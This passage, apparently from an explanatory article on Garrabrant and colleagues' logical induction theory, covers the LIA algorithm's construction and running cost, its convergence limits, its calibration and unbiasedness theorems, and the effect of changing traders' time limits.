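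The sum has infinitely many terms, but a program can calculate it in finite time each day. On day n, only the first n traders are active. For these traders, TradingFirm computes a number C that exceeds the total size of all the trades they could have made so far at any prices. A budget above C dollars doesn't restrict a trader, so all versions of that trader with larger budgets place identical orders. TradingFirm can replace them with a single copy of the uncapped trader whose weight is the sum of theirs.

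### Putting the parts together

On day n, TradingFirm uses the prices from the previous days to write the combined trader's formula. MarketMaker then finds prices at which this formula gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, and these become LIA's price list for the day. The next day, TradingFirm starts again with the longer price history and one more trader.

LIA is a logical inductor because no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. If one could, the combined trader would exploit LIA too, but MarketMaker prevents this by keeping the combined trader's total gain below one dollar. The combined trader is usually far too slow to run in polynomial time, but the proof still holds because MarketMaker works against any trader whose formulas a program can write out.

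The proof also limits how much each individual trader can make, although the limit is extremely loose. The combined trader gains less than one dollar in total and can lose at most two on the other versions, so the share it receives from any one version must be less than three dollars. The version itself therefore gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, which is about 27 quadrillion dollars for the third trader on the list with a budget of $50. If that trader made 50 cents a day from an underpriced theorem, it would take more than 50 quadrillion days to reach the limit. LIA might correct the price much sooner, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

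A trader's place on the list affects when it joins the market and how much weight it gets. If the list runs from the shortest program to the longest and counts every string of bits as a program, about 10³⁰ programs come before the first 100-bit program. A typical 100-bit program would then join the market no earlier than day 10³⁰, with a weight smaller than 2 to the power of −10³⁰. Whoever sets up the list can put any trader near the front, but this pushes others further back.

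### The cost of a single day

Most of LIA's running time goes to searching for prices, writing the combined formula, and computing D_n.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the combined trader trades 20 sentences and MarketMaker considers only ten possible prices for each. That gives 10²⁰ possible price lists. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to assign true and false to the 20 sentences, and MarketMaker has to check a price list against all of them before accepting it. Going through every combination would take about 10²⁶ checks. A machine that did a billion checks a second would need around three billion years.

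The search may end sooner, because MarketMaker stops at the first price list that passes. But ten prices per sentence may be too few for any list to pass. The trader in the table above already needed three decimal places on day 10. With a thousand possible prices for each of the 20 sentences, the number of price lists rises from 10²⁰ to 10⁶⁰. The number of sentences also tends to grow as more traders join, and even with ten prices per sentence, each extra sentence multiplies the number of checks by 20.

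A single check can also be very slow, because it uses the combined trader's formula. A trader can write a number with n digits in about n steps, so a polynomial-time trader can order 10ⁿ shares on day n. To allow for such orders, C would have to exceed 10ⁿ. If TradingFirm were implemented exactly as in the proof, it would have to write out a separate version of each active trader for every whole-dollar budget up to C, which would be more than 10²⁰ versions of each on day 20.

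Budgeter also needs D_n to determine which worlds are plausible, and in the standard example, computing D_n by brute force is already infeasible by day 20. Once D_n is known, Budgeter still has to test whether a truth assignment to the traded sentences is plausible. Garrabrant and colleagues do this by trying every way of assigning true and false to the basic sentences in D_n, meaning those that propositional logic cannot break into smaller parts. A thousand basic sentences would allow about 10³⁰¹ assignments.

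Better methods could remove some of this work. The proof only has to show that each step finishes in finite time, so it uses brute force wherever that simplifies the argument. Any logical inductor has to be slower than the traders it defeats, but not necessarily as slow as LIA.

### Running time and speed of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a formula for LIA's running time. They call it "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, and their definitions leave both orders open. They say they chose the definitions to make the theory clear, not to make the algorithm efficient. The running time also depends on the deductive process D, because LIA has to compute D_n. A slow enough D can make LIA arbitrarily slow.

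With the standard deductive process and a sensible order for the lists, LIA's running time is enormous but grows more slowly than the Ackermann function, because a program could calculate in advance how long each search might take. For instance, it can use the trader's formula to work out how finely spaced the trial prices need to be for one of the lists to pass.

The paper describes a likely trade-off between the time an inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days its prices take to settle, but does not quantify it. Such a trade-off could arise if, for example, an algorithm published LIA's prices for day n² on day n. A price that LIA gets within a cent of its limit by day 1,000,000 would then be equally accurate by day 1,000. Reaching that accuracy would take at least as much computation in total, since the algorithm would still have to work through LIA's first million days.

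A logical inductor's price for each theorem approaches one dollar, so for any theorem there is a day after which the price stays above 99 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor, no program can calculate such a day for every theorem and every required level of accuracy. This is the one firm result about the speed of convergence that applies to every logical inductor.

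Their proof shows that a program of this kind could be used to decide whether any given sentence φ is a theorem, which is known to be impossible. Suppose the program takes a sentence and a margin of error, and outputs a day after which the price must stay within that margin of one dollar if the sentence is a theorem. To test φ, one would run two searches side by side:

- The first search looks for a proof of φ.
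- The second search looks for a broken deadline. It goes through the margins 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, together with later and later days, until it finds a day after the deadline for some margin on which the price of φ is still at least that far below one dollar.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does, because the price meets every deadline. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds, but the second does. By another of the paper's theorems, an inductor's price for an unprovable sentence has a limit below one dollar, so the price misses the deadline for some small enough margin, and the second search finds that margin. One of the two searches always ends and gives the right answer, so the program that calculates the deadlines cannot exist.

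The second search has to try every margin because the limiting price of an unprovable sentence might be 50 cents or 99.9999 cents, and there is no general way to know which. An observer who sees φ priced at 99.9999 cents therefore can't tell from the price alone whether φ is a theorem, even with a faster computer or a more efficient inductor.

The result does not rule out calculating deadlines for particular theorems. Someone with a proof of φ can also run the inductor, if it is computable, and observe the price it assigns to φ, although no finite run will show by itself that the price has settled permanently.

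### Practical use and code

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm, LIA, "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and describe its running time as "abysmal". They also point out that LIA cannot focus on a question that someone wants answered. A mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture could not direct it to work on related sentences, because the list of traders determines what it works on.

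Garrabrant and colleagues compare LIA with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, in which an ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but machine learning widely uses the general idea of combining many predictors and giving more influence to those that do well. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that LIA's way of combining traders will similarly lead to practical methods. Unlike Solomonoff's hypotheses, LIA's traders, such as the one that compares φ with not-not-φ, do not have to predict anything.

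The paper suggests an experiment that would replace the slowest parts of the algorithm. The experiment would cover a narrow subject and use a collection of very fast traders instead of the list of all polynomial-time traders. It would also replace the brute-force search for prices with a standard approximation method, such as gradient descent, which improves a guess through many small steps until the prices are nearly stable. The paper leaves open whether the resulting program would learn logical patterns well.

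Monastic Academy's software package *Logical induction in Python* implements the original algorithm on a small scale. According to its documentation, simplicity took priority over efficiency in the code. At each update, the user supplies a trading algorithm and a sentence to treat as true, and the package returns a set of prices. Because the user supplies the traders, the program does not have to list all polynomial-time traders, but its prices are designed to resist only the traders it has been given.

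The example that comes with the package has just two updates. It prints these prices for two of the sentences involved:

| Sentence | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | $1 | $0 |
| The sky is blue or the sky is green | $0 | $1 |

The first set of prices breaks the laws of probability, because the second sentence must be true whenever the first one is. After the second update, the two prices no longer conflict, but the price of "the sky is blue" has fallen from a dollar to zero. Correct code can produce both results, because the definition of a logical inductor allows any prices for the first few days, and on day 1 MarketMaker accepts any price list that limits the combined trader's gain to 50 cents. The example shows that the algorithm's steps can run on a computer, but two updates are too few to test guarantees about an infinite sequence of days.

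## Guarantees about calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims it gives an 80 per cent probability are true, and likewise for every other probability. Logical inductors are calibrated only in a weaker sense, because they may have to assign probabilities to thousands of sentences before anyone could learn whether the first is true. How much Garrabrant and colleagues can prove about an inductor's calibration depends on how soon a program could work out whether the sentences the inductor has already assigned probabilities to are true.

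The calibration guarantees concern a sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, ... and the market's price for φ_n on day n. Every sentence must be decidable, meaning the theory proves or refutes it, so each price can be compared with a truth value. The error on day n is the price minus the truth value, which is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. A price of 80 cents has an error of −0.2 if the sentence is true and +0.8 if it is false.

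### Errors that average out infinitely often

The weakest result, recurring calibration, concerns only the days on which the price of φ_n is in a chosen range, such as 75 to 85 cents. If the fraction of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is between 75 and 85 per cent. If the fraction does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

Because a trader's orders must change continuously with prices, the theorem replaces the sharp boundaries of the range with a weight between 0 and 1 for each day. With a margin of one cent, the weight is 0 at 75 cents, 1/2 at 75.5 cents, 1 from 76 to 84 cents, and 0 again at 85 cents. The weights must add up to infinity, so that the theorem's conclusion never rests on a limited amount of evidence.

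Calibration alone is easy to fake. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 80 per cent to 100 claims, of which only 60 are true. It can become calibrated by giving the same probability to another 100 claims that it knows are true, since 160 of the 200 are then true.

Garrabrant and colleagues rule out many such tricks with a stronger result, recurring unbiasedness, which allows far more ways of choosing days. A *divergent weighting* is a sequence of weights w_1, w_2, ..., each between 0 and 1, whose sum is infinite. If e_n is the error on day n, the weighted average error through day n is

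(w_1e_1 + w_2e_2 + ... + w_ne_n) / (w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_n).

The theorem covers every divergent weighting that is *market-generable*, meaning that a program can output, in time polynomial in n, a continuous formula that yields w_n from the market's prices. For each such weighting, the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to zero.

A weight of 1 on every day compares the average price with the overall fraction of true sentences. If prices are 10 cents too high on even days and 10 cents too low on odd days, the errors cancel in this comparison, but a weighting that ignores the odd days would reveal them. The weights can also depend on prices. Weights that select prices between 75 and 85 cents imply recurring calibration, because the weighted average price must then lie in that range, and the weighted fraction of true sentences comes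 arbitrarily close to that average infinitely often.

The forecaster who mixed in known truths at 80 per cent fails this test if a fast program can recognise those claims. A weighting can then select them, and if the forecaster keeps adding such claims at 80 per cent forever, the average error on them is always −0.2.

The conditions of the theorem follow from what a trader would need in order to profit from a bias.

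| Object | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences φ_n | efficiently computable | the trader has to write φ_n on day n |
| Weights w_n | market-generable | the trader buys or sells in proportion to w_n |
| Truth of φ_n | decidable, with no time limit | the trader can wait for D to settle its bets |
| Prices | computable, with no time limit | the trader's formula refers to prices by symbols |

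The proof also shows why the theorem guarantees only that the average error returns to zero. Suppose that every day has a weight of 1 and that, from some day before day 99 on, the average error stays below −0.2, so that the market undercharges by more than 20 cents on average. A trader starts on day 99 and buys a thousandth of a share of φ_n on each day n until it has bought one share in total, on day 1,098. If it had traded at this rate from day 1, it would have made more than 20 cents. The 98 days it missed account for at most 9.8 cents of that, so it makes at least 10 cents.

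Another trader can start on day 100, another on day 101, and so on, each buying slightly less per day for slightly longer. A single polynomial-time trader can imitate them all. It limits its possible losses by scaling down new purchases while old ones remain unsettled. Because it also collects at least 10 cents per share on infinitely many purchases, it exploits the market. A trader that sells in the same way prevents the average error from staying above zero by a fixed amount.

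This strategy works only if the average is still low when the trader stops buying. If the average error keeps dipping to −0.4 and recovering, the trader may stop after a recovery and make nothing, and it has no general way to tell in advance when to stop. The proof rules out a permanent bias but not a recurring one. It also rules out the average jumping over zero, because each day changes the average less as the total weight grows.

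### A market that looks badly calibrated

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which every price is reasonable but the average error should not converge. The sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a cluster make the same claim. In the first cluster, the claim is that the Ack(1,1)th digit of π is even. In the second, it is that the Ack(2,2)th digit is even, and so on. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should price every sentence at about 50 cents.

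Digits 3, 7 and 61 of π after the decimal point are 1, 6 and 5, so the first cluster is false, the second true and the third false. The fourth digit is too far along to look up, so the table is filled in on the assumption that the answers keep alternating.

| Day | Cluster just finished | True sentences so far | Average error at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first, false | 0 of 1 | +0.50 |
| 11 | second, true | 10 of 11 | −0.41 |
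| 111 | third, false | 10 of 111 | +0.41 |
| 1,111 | fourth, true | 1,010 of 1,111 | −0.41 |
| 11,111 | fifth, false | 1,010 of 11,111 | +0.41 |

Each cluster contains about nine tenths of all the sentences so far, so its answer dominates the average. The average error is exactly zero on days 2, 20, 202 and 2,020, and it would keep crossing zero forever at longer and longer intervals, which is all that recurring unbiasedness guarantees. The market's record would still be badly wrong at the end of every cluster.

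A different constant price would not help. At 90 cents, the average error would be close to zero after a true cluster but about +0.8 after a false one. The average error can converge to zero only if the market's average price within each late cluster is close to the truth, which amounts to predicting the digit. A theorem guaranteeing convergence for every market-generable weighting would therefore require logical inductors to predict digits that may be unpredictable.

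Garrabrant and colleagues reject removing the correlation by checking conditional probabilities, such as the probability of the second sentence in a cluster given that the first is true, because one usually wants the probability of the sentence itself. Calculating that for sentence 101 would require combining the conditional probabilities for all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers to the first hundred sentences, and tiny errors in so many terms could make the total useless. If the sentences are unpredictable, the probability of each set of answers also shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer, and prices conditional on something so improbable need not be sensible.

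### What faster answers would change

The clusters are difficult because the forecaster learns the answers only after a delay. If it learned whether each sentence was true before assigning a probability to the next, it would have to guess only at the start of each cluster and could then repeat the last answer until the cluster ended.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a forecaster that predicts a sequence of ones and zeros and sees each outcome before making the next prediction. No ordinary computer could run this forecaster exactly. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can also consult the device.

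Kusum proves that this forecaster's weighted average error converges to zero on every sequence. The weight on each day must be a computable function of that day's prediction, and the weights must add up to infinity, but computing them may take any amount of time. The result is stronger, in that it covers every sequence, than an older theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid, which says that a Bayesian forecaster is calibrated with probability 1 according to its own, possibly wrong, probabilities.

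The same forecaster also learns any computable rule that correctly predicts some of the outcomes, even if the others follow no rule. "Repeat the last answer, except at the start of a cluster" is such a rule, so the forecaster would eventually predict nearly every sentence in the clusters correctly. This shows that correlated answers alone do not prevent convergence, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the forecaster is a different and more powerful kind of predictor than a logical inductor.

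### Unbiasedness from feedback

A trader in logical induction has to compute the answers to earlier questions itself. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error converges to zero on days far enough apart for a program to compute each answer before the next of those days.

The theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, uses a strictly increasing deferral function f, which is a function with f(n) greater than n whose value a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). Call f(1), f(2), f(3), ... the betting days. As before, the sentences must be efficiently computable and decidable, and the divergent weighting must be market-generable. There are two further conditions:

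- The weights are zero except on betting days.
- Some program can compute the truth of the sentence for day f(n) in O(f(n+1)) steps, which means at most a constant times f(n+1).

Under the second condition, a program has enough time to decide each sentence by the next betting day. For such a weighting, the average error converges to zero instead of repeatedly moving away from it, as happens with the clusters.

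Suppose the fastest method of settling the sentence for day m takes 2ᵐ steps. If the first betting day is day 2, the following schedule meets the condition.

| Betting day | Steps needed to settle its sentence | Next betting day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits |

A schedule could start on another day, such as day 3, and continue with days 8, 256 and 2²⁵⁶. Either way, the theorem covers only a tiny fraction of the days. In the schedule above, the average includes only four sentences before a day whose number has 19,729 digits. If the weighting also counts the days in between, the theorem no longer applies, and the only remaining guarantee is recurring unbiasedness.

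The proof works with betting days slightly closer together than the theorem states, because it only requires the truth to be computable in time polynomial in f(n+1). For instance, the schedule 6, 8, 16, 256, 2¹²⁸ would work, since settling each sentence takes time equal to the square of the next betting day's number. But the days cannot be much closer than this, because the gaps must still grow exponentially for any fixed power that the proof allows.

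The theorem adds nothing new unless the gaps between betting days eventually outgrow every fixed power of the earlier day. Suppose each betting day is at most the cube of the one before. If a program can settle the sentence for day m by the next betting day, it needs at most about m³ steps, so a polynomial-time trader can settle it on day m. A logical inductor learns to price such sentences correctly by day m, because otherwise the trader could profit from knowing the answers. This already implies that the average error converges to zero, without this theorem.

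### How the trader gets paid without a proof

The feedback condition limits how long the truth takes to compute by any method, but not how long the deductive process D takes to settle it. Suppose a program can settle the sentence for day m in 2ᵐ steps, but D does not prove or refute it until day Ack(m,m). The schedule 2, 4, 16, 65,536 still satisfies the condition.

A fast D would not be enough by itself. If D gave the answer to each sentence on the next day, but every program that could compute the answer took Ack(m,m) steps, the schedule would fail the condition, because traders could not quickly reproduce D's output.

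The proof does not depend on D's speed because the trader sells its shares before D settles them. Suppose the average error keeps falling well below zero, so that the market's prices are repeatedly too low. On each betting day, the trader buys shares of that day's sentence, then sells them at the market price on the next betting day.

A program can compute whether the sentence is true in time polynomial in the new day's number, so a logical inductor has to learn to price such sentences correctly by that day, or a trader who computed the answers could exploit it. A true sentence therefore resells for close to a dollar and a false one for close to zero, even if the deductive process D won't settle either for a very long time.

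The trader stakes only a small fraction of its wealth at a time. Suppose it starts with a dollar, a share always costs 50 cents when it bets, and it buys a tenth of a share for each dollar it has. It first buys a tenth of a share for 5 cents. If the sentence is true, it sells this holding for about 10 cents and has about $1.05. If the sentence is false, the holding is nearly worthless and the trader has about 95 cents. If 90 of the first 100 sentences are true, its dollar grows to about 1.05⁹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰, or $48. The trader never stakes everything it has, so it cannot lose more than the initial dollar.

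Because each bet closes before the next one opens, the trader's wealth reflects the results of all its bets so far. Whenever the average error is well below zero, this wealth is at least exponential in the total weight, up to a constant factor. The total weight grows without limit, so if the average error fell below some fixed negative level infinitely often, the trader's wealth would be unbounded, which is impossible against a logical inductor. The reverse strategy similarly rules out an average error that rises above some fixed positive level infinitely often. The average error therefore converges to zero.

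A trader that bet every day would have to place all its bets on a large cluster before any program could settle the first one. The bets would win or lose together, so a thousand of them would provide no more evidence of the market's bias than a single bet. Garrabrant and colleagues call the feedback result "perhaps the best we can hope for" on sequences like this one.

### Prices for unpredictable sentences

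The average error can be zero even if every individual price is wrong. However, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the individual prices converge for sentences that look random.

A sequence of decidable sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency p, relative to a given market, if the weighted fraction of true sentences converges to p for every market-generable divergent weighting. No selection rule based on a fast program and the market's prices can then pick out an infinite set of days on which the long-run frequency of true sentences differs from p. If the sequence is also efficiently computable, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p.

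Suppose p is 10 per cent, but the market prices the sentence at 6 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can buy when the price is below 8 cents, shrinking its orders smoothly to zero as the price rises to 8 cents. Its purchases form a market-generable weighting, so by assumption about a tenth of the shares it buys will pay a dollar. The shares cost less than 8 cents each and pay 10 cents on average, so the trader makes at least 2 cents a share in the long run.

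Unlike the trader in the feedback proof, this one holds its shares until D settles them and uses the delayed check described earlier to find out when it can buy again. D can therefore be arbitrarily slow.

The clusters are not pseudorandom in this sense. In the example above, if every day has a weight of 1, the fraction of true sentences swings between about 9 and 91 per cent and never converges. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a broader version of the theorem that tests a sequence only with *patient* weightings. A weighting is patient if, for some deferral function f, the total weight from day n to day f(n) stays below a constant that is the same for every n.

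If f(n) = 10n, a patient weighting can give only a limited total weight to any one cluster, because every cluster ends before the day number reaches ten times that of its first day. A cluster of a billion identical sentences therefore counts for no more than a few separate sentences would. If the parity of the digits is unpredictable, the weighted fraction of true sentences should converge to one half for every patient weighting, and the theorem then implies that the price of each day's sentence converges to 50 cents. The market's average error would still swing between about −0.4 and +0.4, even as its individual prices approached the best available estimate.

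This way of handling delays draws on earlier work on online learning, in which an algorithm makes predictions while its data are still arriving. According to Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, most such work assumes immediate feedback. They mention that this assumption fails for software that fetches web pages before a user requests them, because the software has to choose more pages before it learns whether the user wanted the earlier ones.

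The broader theorem also allows the right price to change from day to day. If the odd-numbered sentences state that some remote digit is a 7 and the even-numbered ones state that it is even, the market's prices come to alternate between about 10 and 50 cents. The target prices can also depend on the market's other prices, as long as the targets are market-generable.

### Unpredictable for whom?

The 10-cent price for "digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7" rests on the assumption that this sequence is pseudorandom relative to the market. Garrabrant and colleagues state this as an assumption and do not prove it. It requires 7s to make up a tenth of the selected digits for every market-generable weighting, including weightings that select:

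- every third day;
- the days on which digit number n is even;
- the days on which the market charges more than 12 cents for the claim that digit number Ack(n,n) is an 8.

If 7s made up 15 per cent of the digits in one of these selections, the sequence would not be pseudorandom, so the theorem would not guarantee a price of 10 cents. Recurring unbiasedness would require the average price on the selected days to come arbitrarily close to 15 cents infinitely often.

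The assumption is stronger than the claim that no polynomial-time program can predict the digits, because a weighting can also use the market's prices, which may come from far longer calculations. Suppose a market computed each digit in full and priced true sentences at a dollar and false ones at zero. Using the price of φ_n as the weight for day n would select exactly the true sentences, so the sequence would not be pseudorandom relative to that market, however hard the digits were for fast programs to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore refer, in their informal summary of the result, to sequences that look random to reasoners with as much running time as the inductor.

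The position of the digit also matters. The abstract of "Logical Induction" uses "the nth digit of π is a 7" as its example, assuming that late digits are hard to predict. But a program can compute the first n digits of π in time polynomial in n. If φ_n is the claim that the nth digit is a 7, a trader can compute on day n whether φ_n is true, and a logical inductor has to learn to price it close to zero or a dollar by that day. The formal example avoids this problem by using digit number Ack(n,n).

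Giving traders more time would change the right price for some digits. The table compares polynomial-time traders with exponential-time traders, assuming the definition of market-generable changes in the same way. The 10-cent entries depend on the digits being pseudorandom relative to the market in question.

| φ_n claims that this digit of π is a 7 | Price on day n with polynomial-time traders | Price on day n with exponential-time traders |
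|---|---|---|
| digit number n | near $0 or $1 | near $0 or $1 |
| digit number 2ⁿ | about 10 cents | near $0 or $1 |
| digit number Ack(n,n) | about 10 cents | about 10 cents |

The prices in the second row differ because standard methods take exponential time to compute digit number 2ⁿ, and only the traders in the last column have that much time. The digits are the same in both columns, and the right price depends on which traders must be unable to exploit the market.

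## What happens when the time limits are changed

If traders could compute for any finite time, no logical inductor would exist over a theory such as Peano arithmetic. Raising or lowering the polynomial limit still allows one to exist, but changes the standard its prices must meet and how long they take to compute.

### Traders with no time limit

A theory can represent computations if it has a formula for each computable function and proves the function's correct value for every input. Peano arithmetic can do this, so it proves or disproves any claim about the output of a program that finishes, even if running the program would take longer than the age of the universe.

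A program computes the market's prices, so the theory also settles claims about those prices. Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". The language of arithmetic has no expression for "this sentence", but logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves. χ_n takes little time to write down because it contains the market's program rather than the program's output.

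A trader that bought χ_n below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would profit at every market price, but the continuity rule prohibits this abrupt switch from buying to selling. Garrabrant and colleagues use a sentence like χ_n to explain why they need the rule.

A trader with unlimited time can get the same result without a jump in its formula. Its program runs the market's program for day n, finds the price of χ_n, and then writes the formula. If the price is below 50 cents, it writes "buy one share". Otherwise, it writes "sell one share". Both formulas are constant, so both are continuous.

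| Price of χ_n | Is χ_n true? | Order | Final profit | Largest possible loss before D settles χ_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | yes | buy | 70 cents | 30 cents |
| 49 cents | yes | buy | 51 cents | 49 cents |
| 50 cents | no | sell | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 90 cents | no | sell | 90 cents | 10 cents |

The trader makes at least 50 cents on every bet, but until D settles the bet, there may be plausible worlds in which the trader loses. To limit these losses, the trader runs D's program each day and places no new bet until D has settled the previous one. It is then never more than 50 cents down, and after 100 settled bets it is at least $50 up. D eventually settles every χ_n, so the trader's profits have no upper bound and it exploits the market.

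This works against any computable market, because the trader's program contains the market's program. LIA avoids exploitation by calculating the traders' formulas and then choosing prices in response. It can't do that here, because calculating this trader's formula requires the day's prices, so the two programs would call each other for ever.

An uncomputable market could resist every computable trader if it had access to a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether any given program ever finishes. The market could go through all programs, use the oracle instead of time limits to skip any that never produce a strategy for the day, and otherwise proceed as LIA does. No computable trader could run this market's program, because no ordinary program computes its prices.

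The argument also depends on the theory being able to represent computations. Suppose every sentence in the language is built from a single basic sentence A using "and", "or" and "not", and D contains A from day 1. Only one world is ever plausible, and a fast program can price each sentence at its value in that world. Every trade is then worth zero, so no trader can exploit the market, however much time it has.

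### How slow an inductor has to be

The same strategy shows that a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic cannot compute all its prices in polynomial time. If a program could compute the price of χ_n on day n in polynomial time, a polynomial-time trader could run it and place the bets in the table. A trader without time to compute D_n could use the delayed check for settled bets and still exploit the market. This result also holds for any theory that can represent computations.

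A logical inductor must take more than n² steps to price χ_n on all but finitely many days. Suppose a trader runs the market's program for n² steps on day n, and skips that day if the program has not priced χ_n by then. If the program finished in time on infinitely many days, the trader could place infinitely many bets and exploit the market, so the market would not be a logical inductor. The same reasoning applies to n¹⁰⁰ steps, or any other fixed power of n.

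This lower bound is far below LIA's running time. For example, a running time of n raised to the power log₂ n eventually exceeds every polynomial, so the argument does not exclude it. On day 1,000 that is about 10³⁰ steps, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. The argument doesn't show that such a fast inductor exists. It also applies only to the prices of the sentences χ_n, and other prices on the same day might be much quicker to compute.

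*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, points out that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and no usable estimates of how much computation particular tasks need. The argument about χ_n supplies one upper bound, since it shows that no polynomial-time reasoner can meet the criterion. It does not help estimate the time needed to price a sentence such as a conjecture about prime numbers.

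### Traders with more time

Every logical inductor contains another one that resists exponential-time traders. The new inductor's prices on day n are the original's prices on day 2^(2ⁿ), so its first four days are the original's days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Its deductive process uses the same renumbering, so on new day 3 it has the sentences that the original process, D, had proved by day 256. A trader is exponential-time here if, for some constant c, its program takes at most c × 2^(n^c) steps on new day n.

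The proof turns an exponential-time trader that exploits the new market into a polynomial-time trader that exploits the original one. On original day m, the polynomial-time trader checks whether m has the form 2^(2ⁿ). If it doesn't, the trader places no orders. If it does, the trader runs the exponential-time trader's program on input n and converts the day numbers in the resulting formula to those of the original market.

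This is fast enough because the original day numbers grow faster than the exponential-time trader's running time. The table shows a trader that takes 2^(n²) steps on new day n.

| New day n | Original day | Trader's steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 | 512 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | about 34 million |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 69 billion |

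From new day 5 on, the trader takes fewer steps than the number of the original day. This eventually happens for any c, because 2ⁿ overtakes n^c.

The polynomial-time trader also makes the same profits as the exponential-time trader, because it holds the same shares on the days that both markets include and keeps them unchanged in between. D can only rule out worlds during that time, so waiting creates no new possible losses. The polynomial-time trader's net worth is therefore bounded below but not above, which contradicts the assumption that the original market is a logical inductor.

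How far apart the days must be depends on what "exponential" means. If the traders' limit were c × 2^(cn) steps, days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would be far enough apart, because 2^(cn) is a fixed power of the original day number, 2ⁿ. Those days are too close together for a trader that takes 2^(n²) steps, because 2^(n²) is 2ⁿ raised to the power n, which grows faster than any fixed power of 2ⁿ.

D must be renumbered along with the prices. Otherwise, the new market might price some false sentences at zero long before D refutes them, and a trader could collect a share of a new one every day for nothing. If D refuted them slowly enough, the number of shares that might still pay a dollar would grow without limit. The trader would then exploit the market, even though all its shares would eventually prove worthless.

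The converse fails because the prices on the other days can be anything. If a logical inductor's prices on those days are all replaced with zero on odd days and one dollar on even days, the selected prices still form an inductor against exponential-time traders, but the full sequence does not converge. By contrast, if exponential-time traders cannot exploit an inductor, polynomial-time traders cannot exploit it either, relative to the same deductive process, because every polynomial-time trader also runs within the exponential limit.

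The same proof works for the days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f is any strictly increasing deferral function, and for traders that have time polynomial in f(n) on new day n. If f(n) = Ack(n,n), traders have time to compute the Ack(n,n)th digit of π, so the new market learns to price claims about that digit close to zero or a dollar by new day n. The original market also does this by day Ack(n,n). The new market resists more powerful traders, but the original market eventually learns everything the new one does.

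Building an inductor directly against stronger traders, without skipping days, changes its prices on a given day. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* uses this to show that the average of two logical inductors may not be a logical inductor. The first inductor prices a sequence of sentences at about 50 cents, even though a program can compute in f(n) steps whether the nth sentence is true. The sequence could be, for example, the sentences χ_n about that inductor's own prices. The second inductor is built by LIA's method, but with traders that have time polynomial in f(n). These traders can compute the answers, so the second inductor must eventually price true sentences near a dollar and false ones near zero.

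The average of the two prices is about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one. A polynomial-time trader may not have time to compute whether a sentence is true, but it can infer this from the average price. It could, for instance, order 4 × (price − 1/2) shares, buying one share at 75 cents or selling one at 25 cents, and make about 25 cents either way. By waiting for D to settle each sentence before betting on a later one, the trader exploits the averaged market.

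### Traders with less time

A limit of n² steps, up to a constant factor, would exclude some of the traders the proofs rely on. Garrabrant and colleagues say they use polynomial time because of its closure properties, meaning that certain ways of combining polynomial-time programs produce another polynomial-time program. The table shows the running times of some of these combinations when each program being combined takes n² steps.

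| What a trader in the proofs may have to do on day n | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| write down sentence number n² | n⁴ |
| recompute the sentences for every earlier day | about n³/3 |
| imitate n other traders | n³ |
| check whether D has settled n earlier bets | n³ |

On day 100, recomputing all the sentences so far would take about 338,000 steps, but a limit of n² allows 10,000. A larger constant factor would only postpone the problem. Polynomial time avoids it, because a polynomial multiplied by n is still a polynomial.

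Some of these losses are easy to repair. A trader can spend fewer steps each day checking for settled bets, though it will find out about them later. Other losses weaken the theorems. A theorem that covers the nth sentence on day n would no longer imply anything about sentence n² on day n, because the sequence of square-numbered sentences might take too long to write out.

Simple traders would still fit within an n² time limit, including the one that compares φ with not-not-φ and the one in the convergence proof, whose formula grows only in proportion to n. The prices of an inductor built against n²-time traders would therefore still converge.

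The choice of computer would also matter more. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. A machine with one tape may need about n² steps for a task that a machine with two tapes can do in about n. The two machines therefore have different sets of n²-time traders but the same set of polynomial-time traders.

In return, a lower limit on traders' running time would reduce the minimum running time of an inductor. A trader with n² steps could place the bets on χ_n only against a market that prices χ_n in about n² steps, so the argument would no longer rule out an inductor that takes n³ steps. But lowering the limit would do little to speed up LIA, which would still have to compute D_n and search for prices by brute force.

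### An agent almost as fast as its hypotheses

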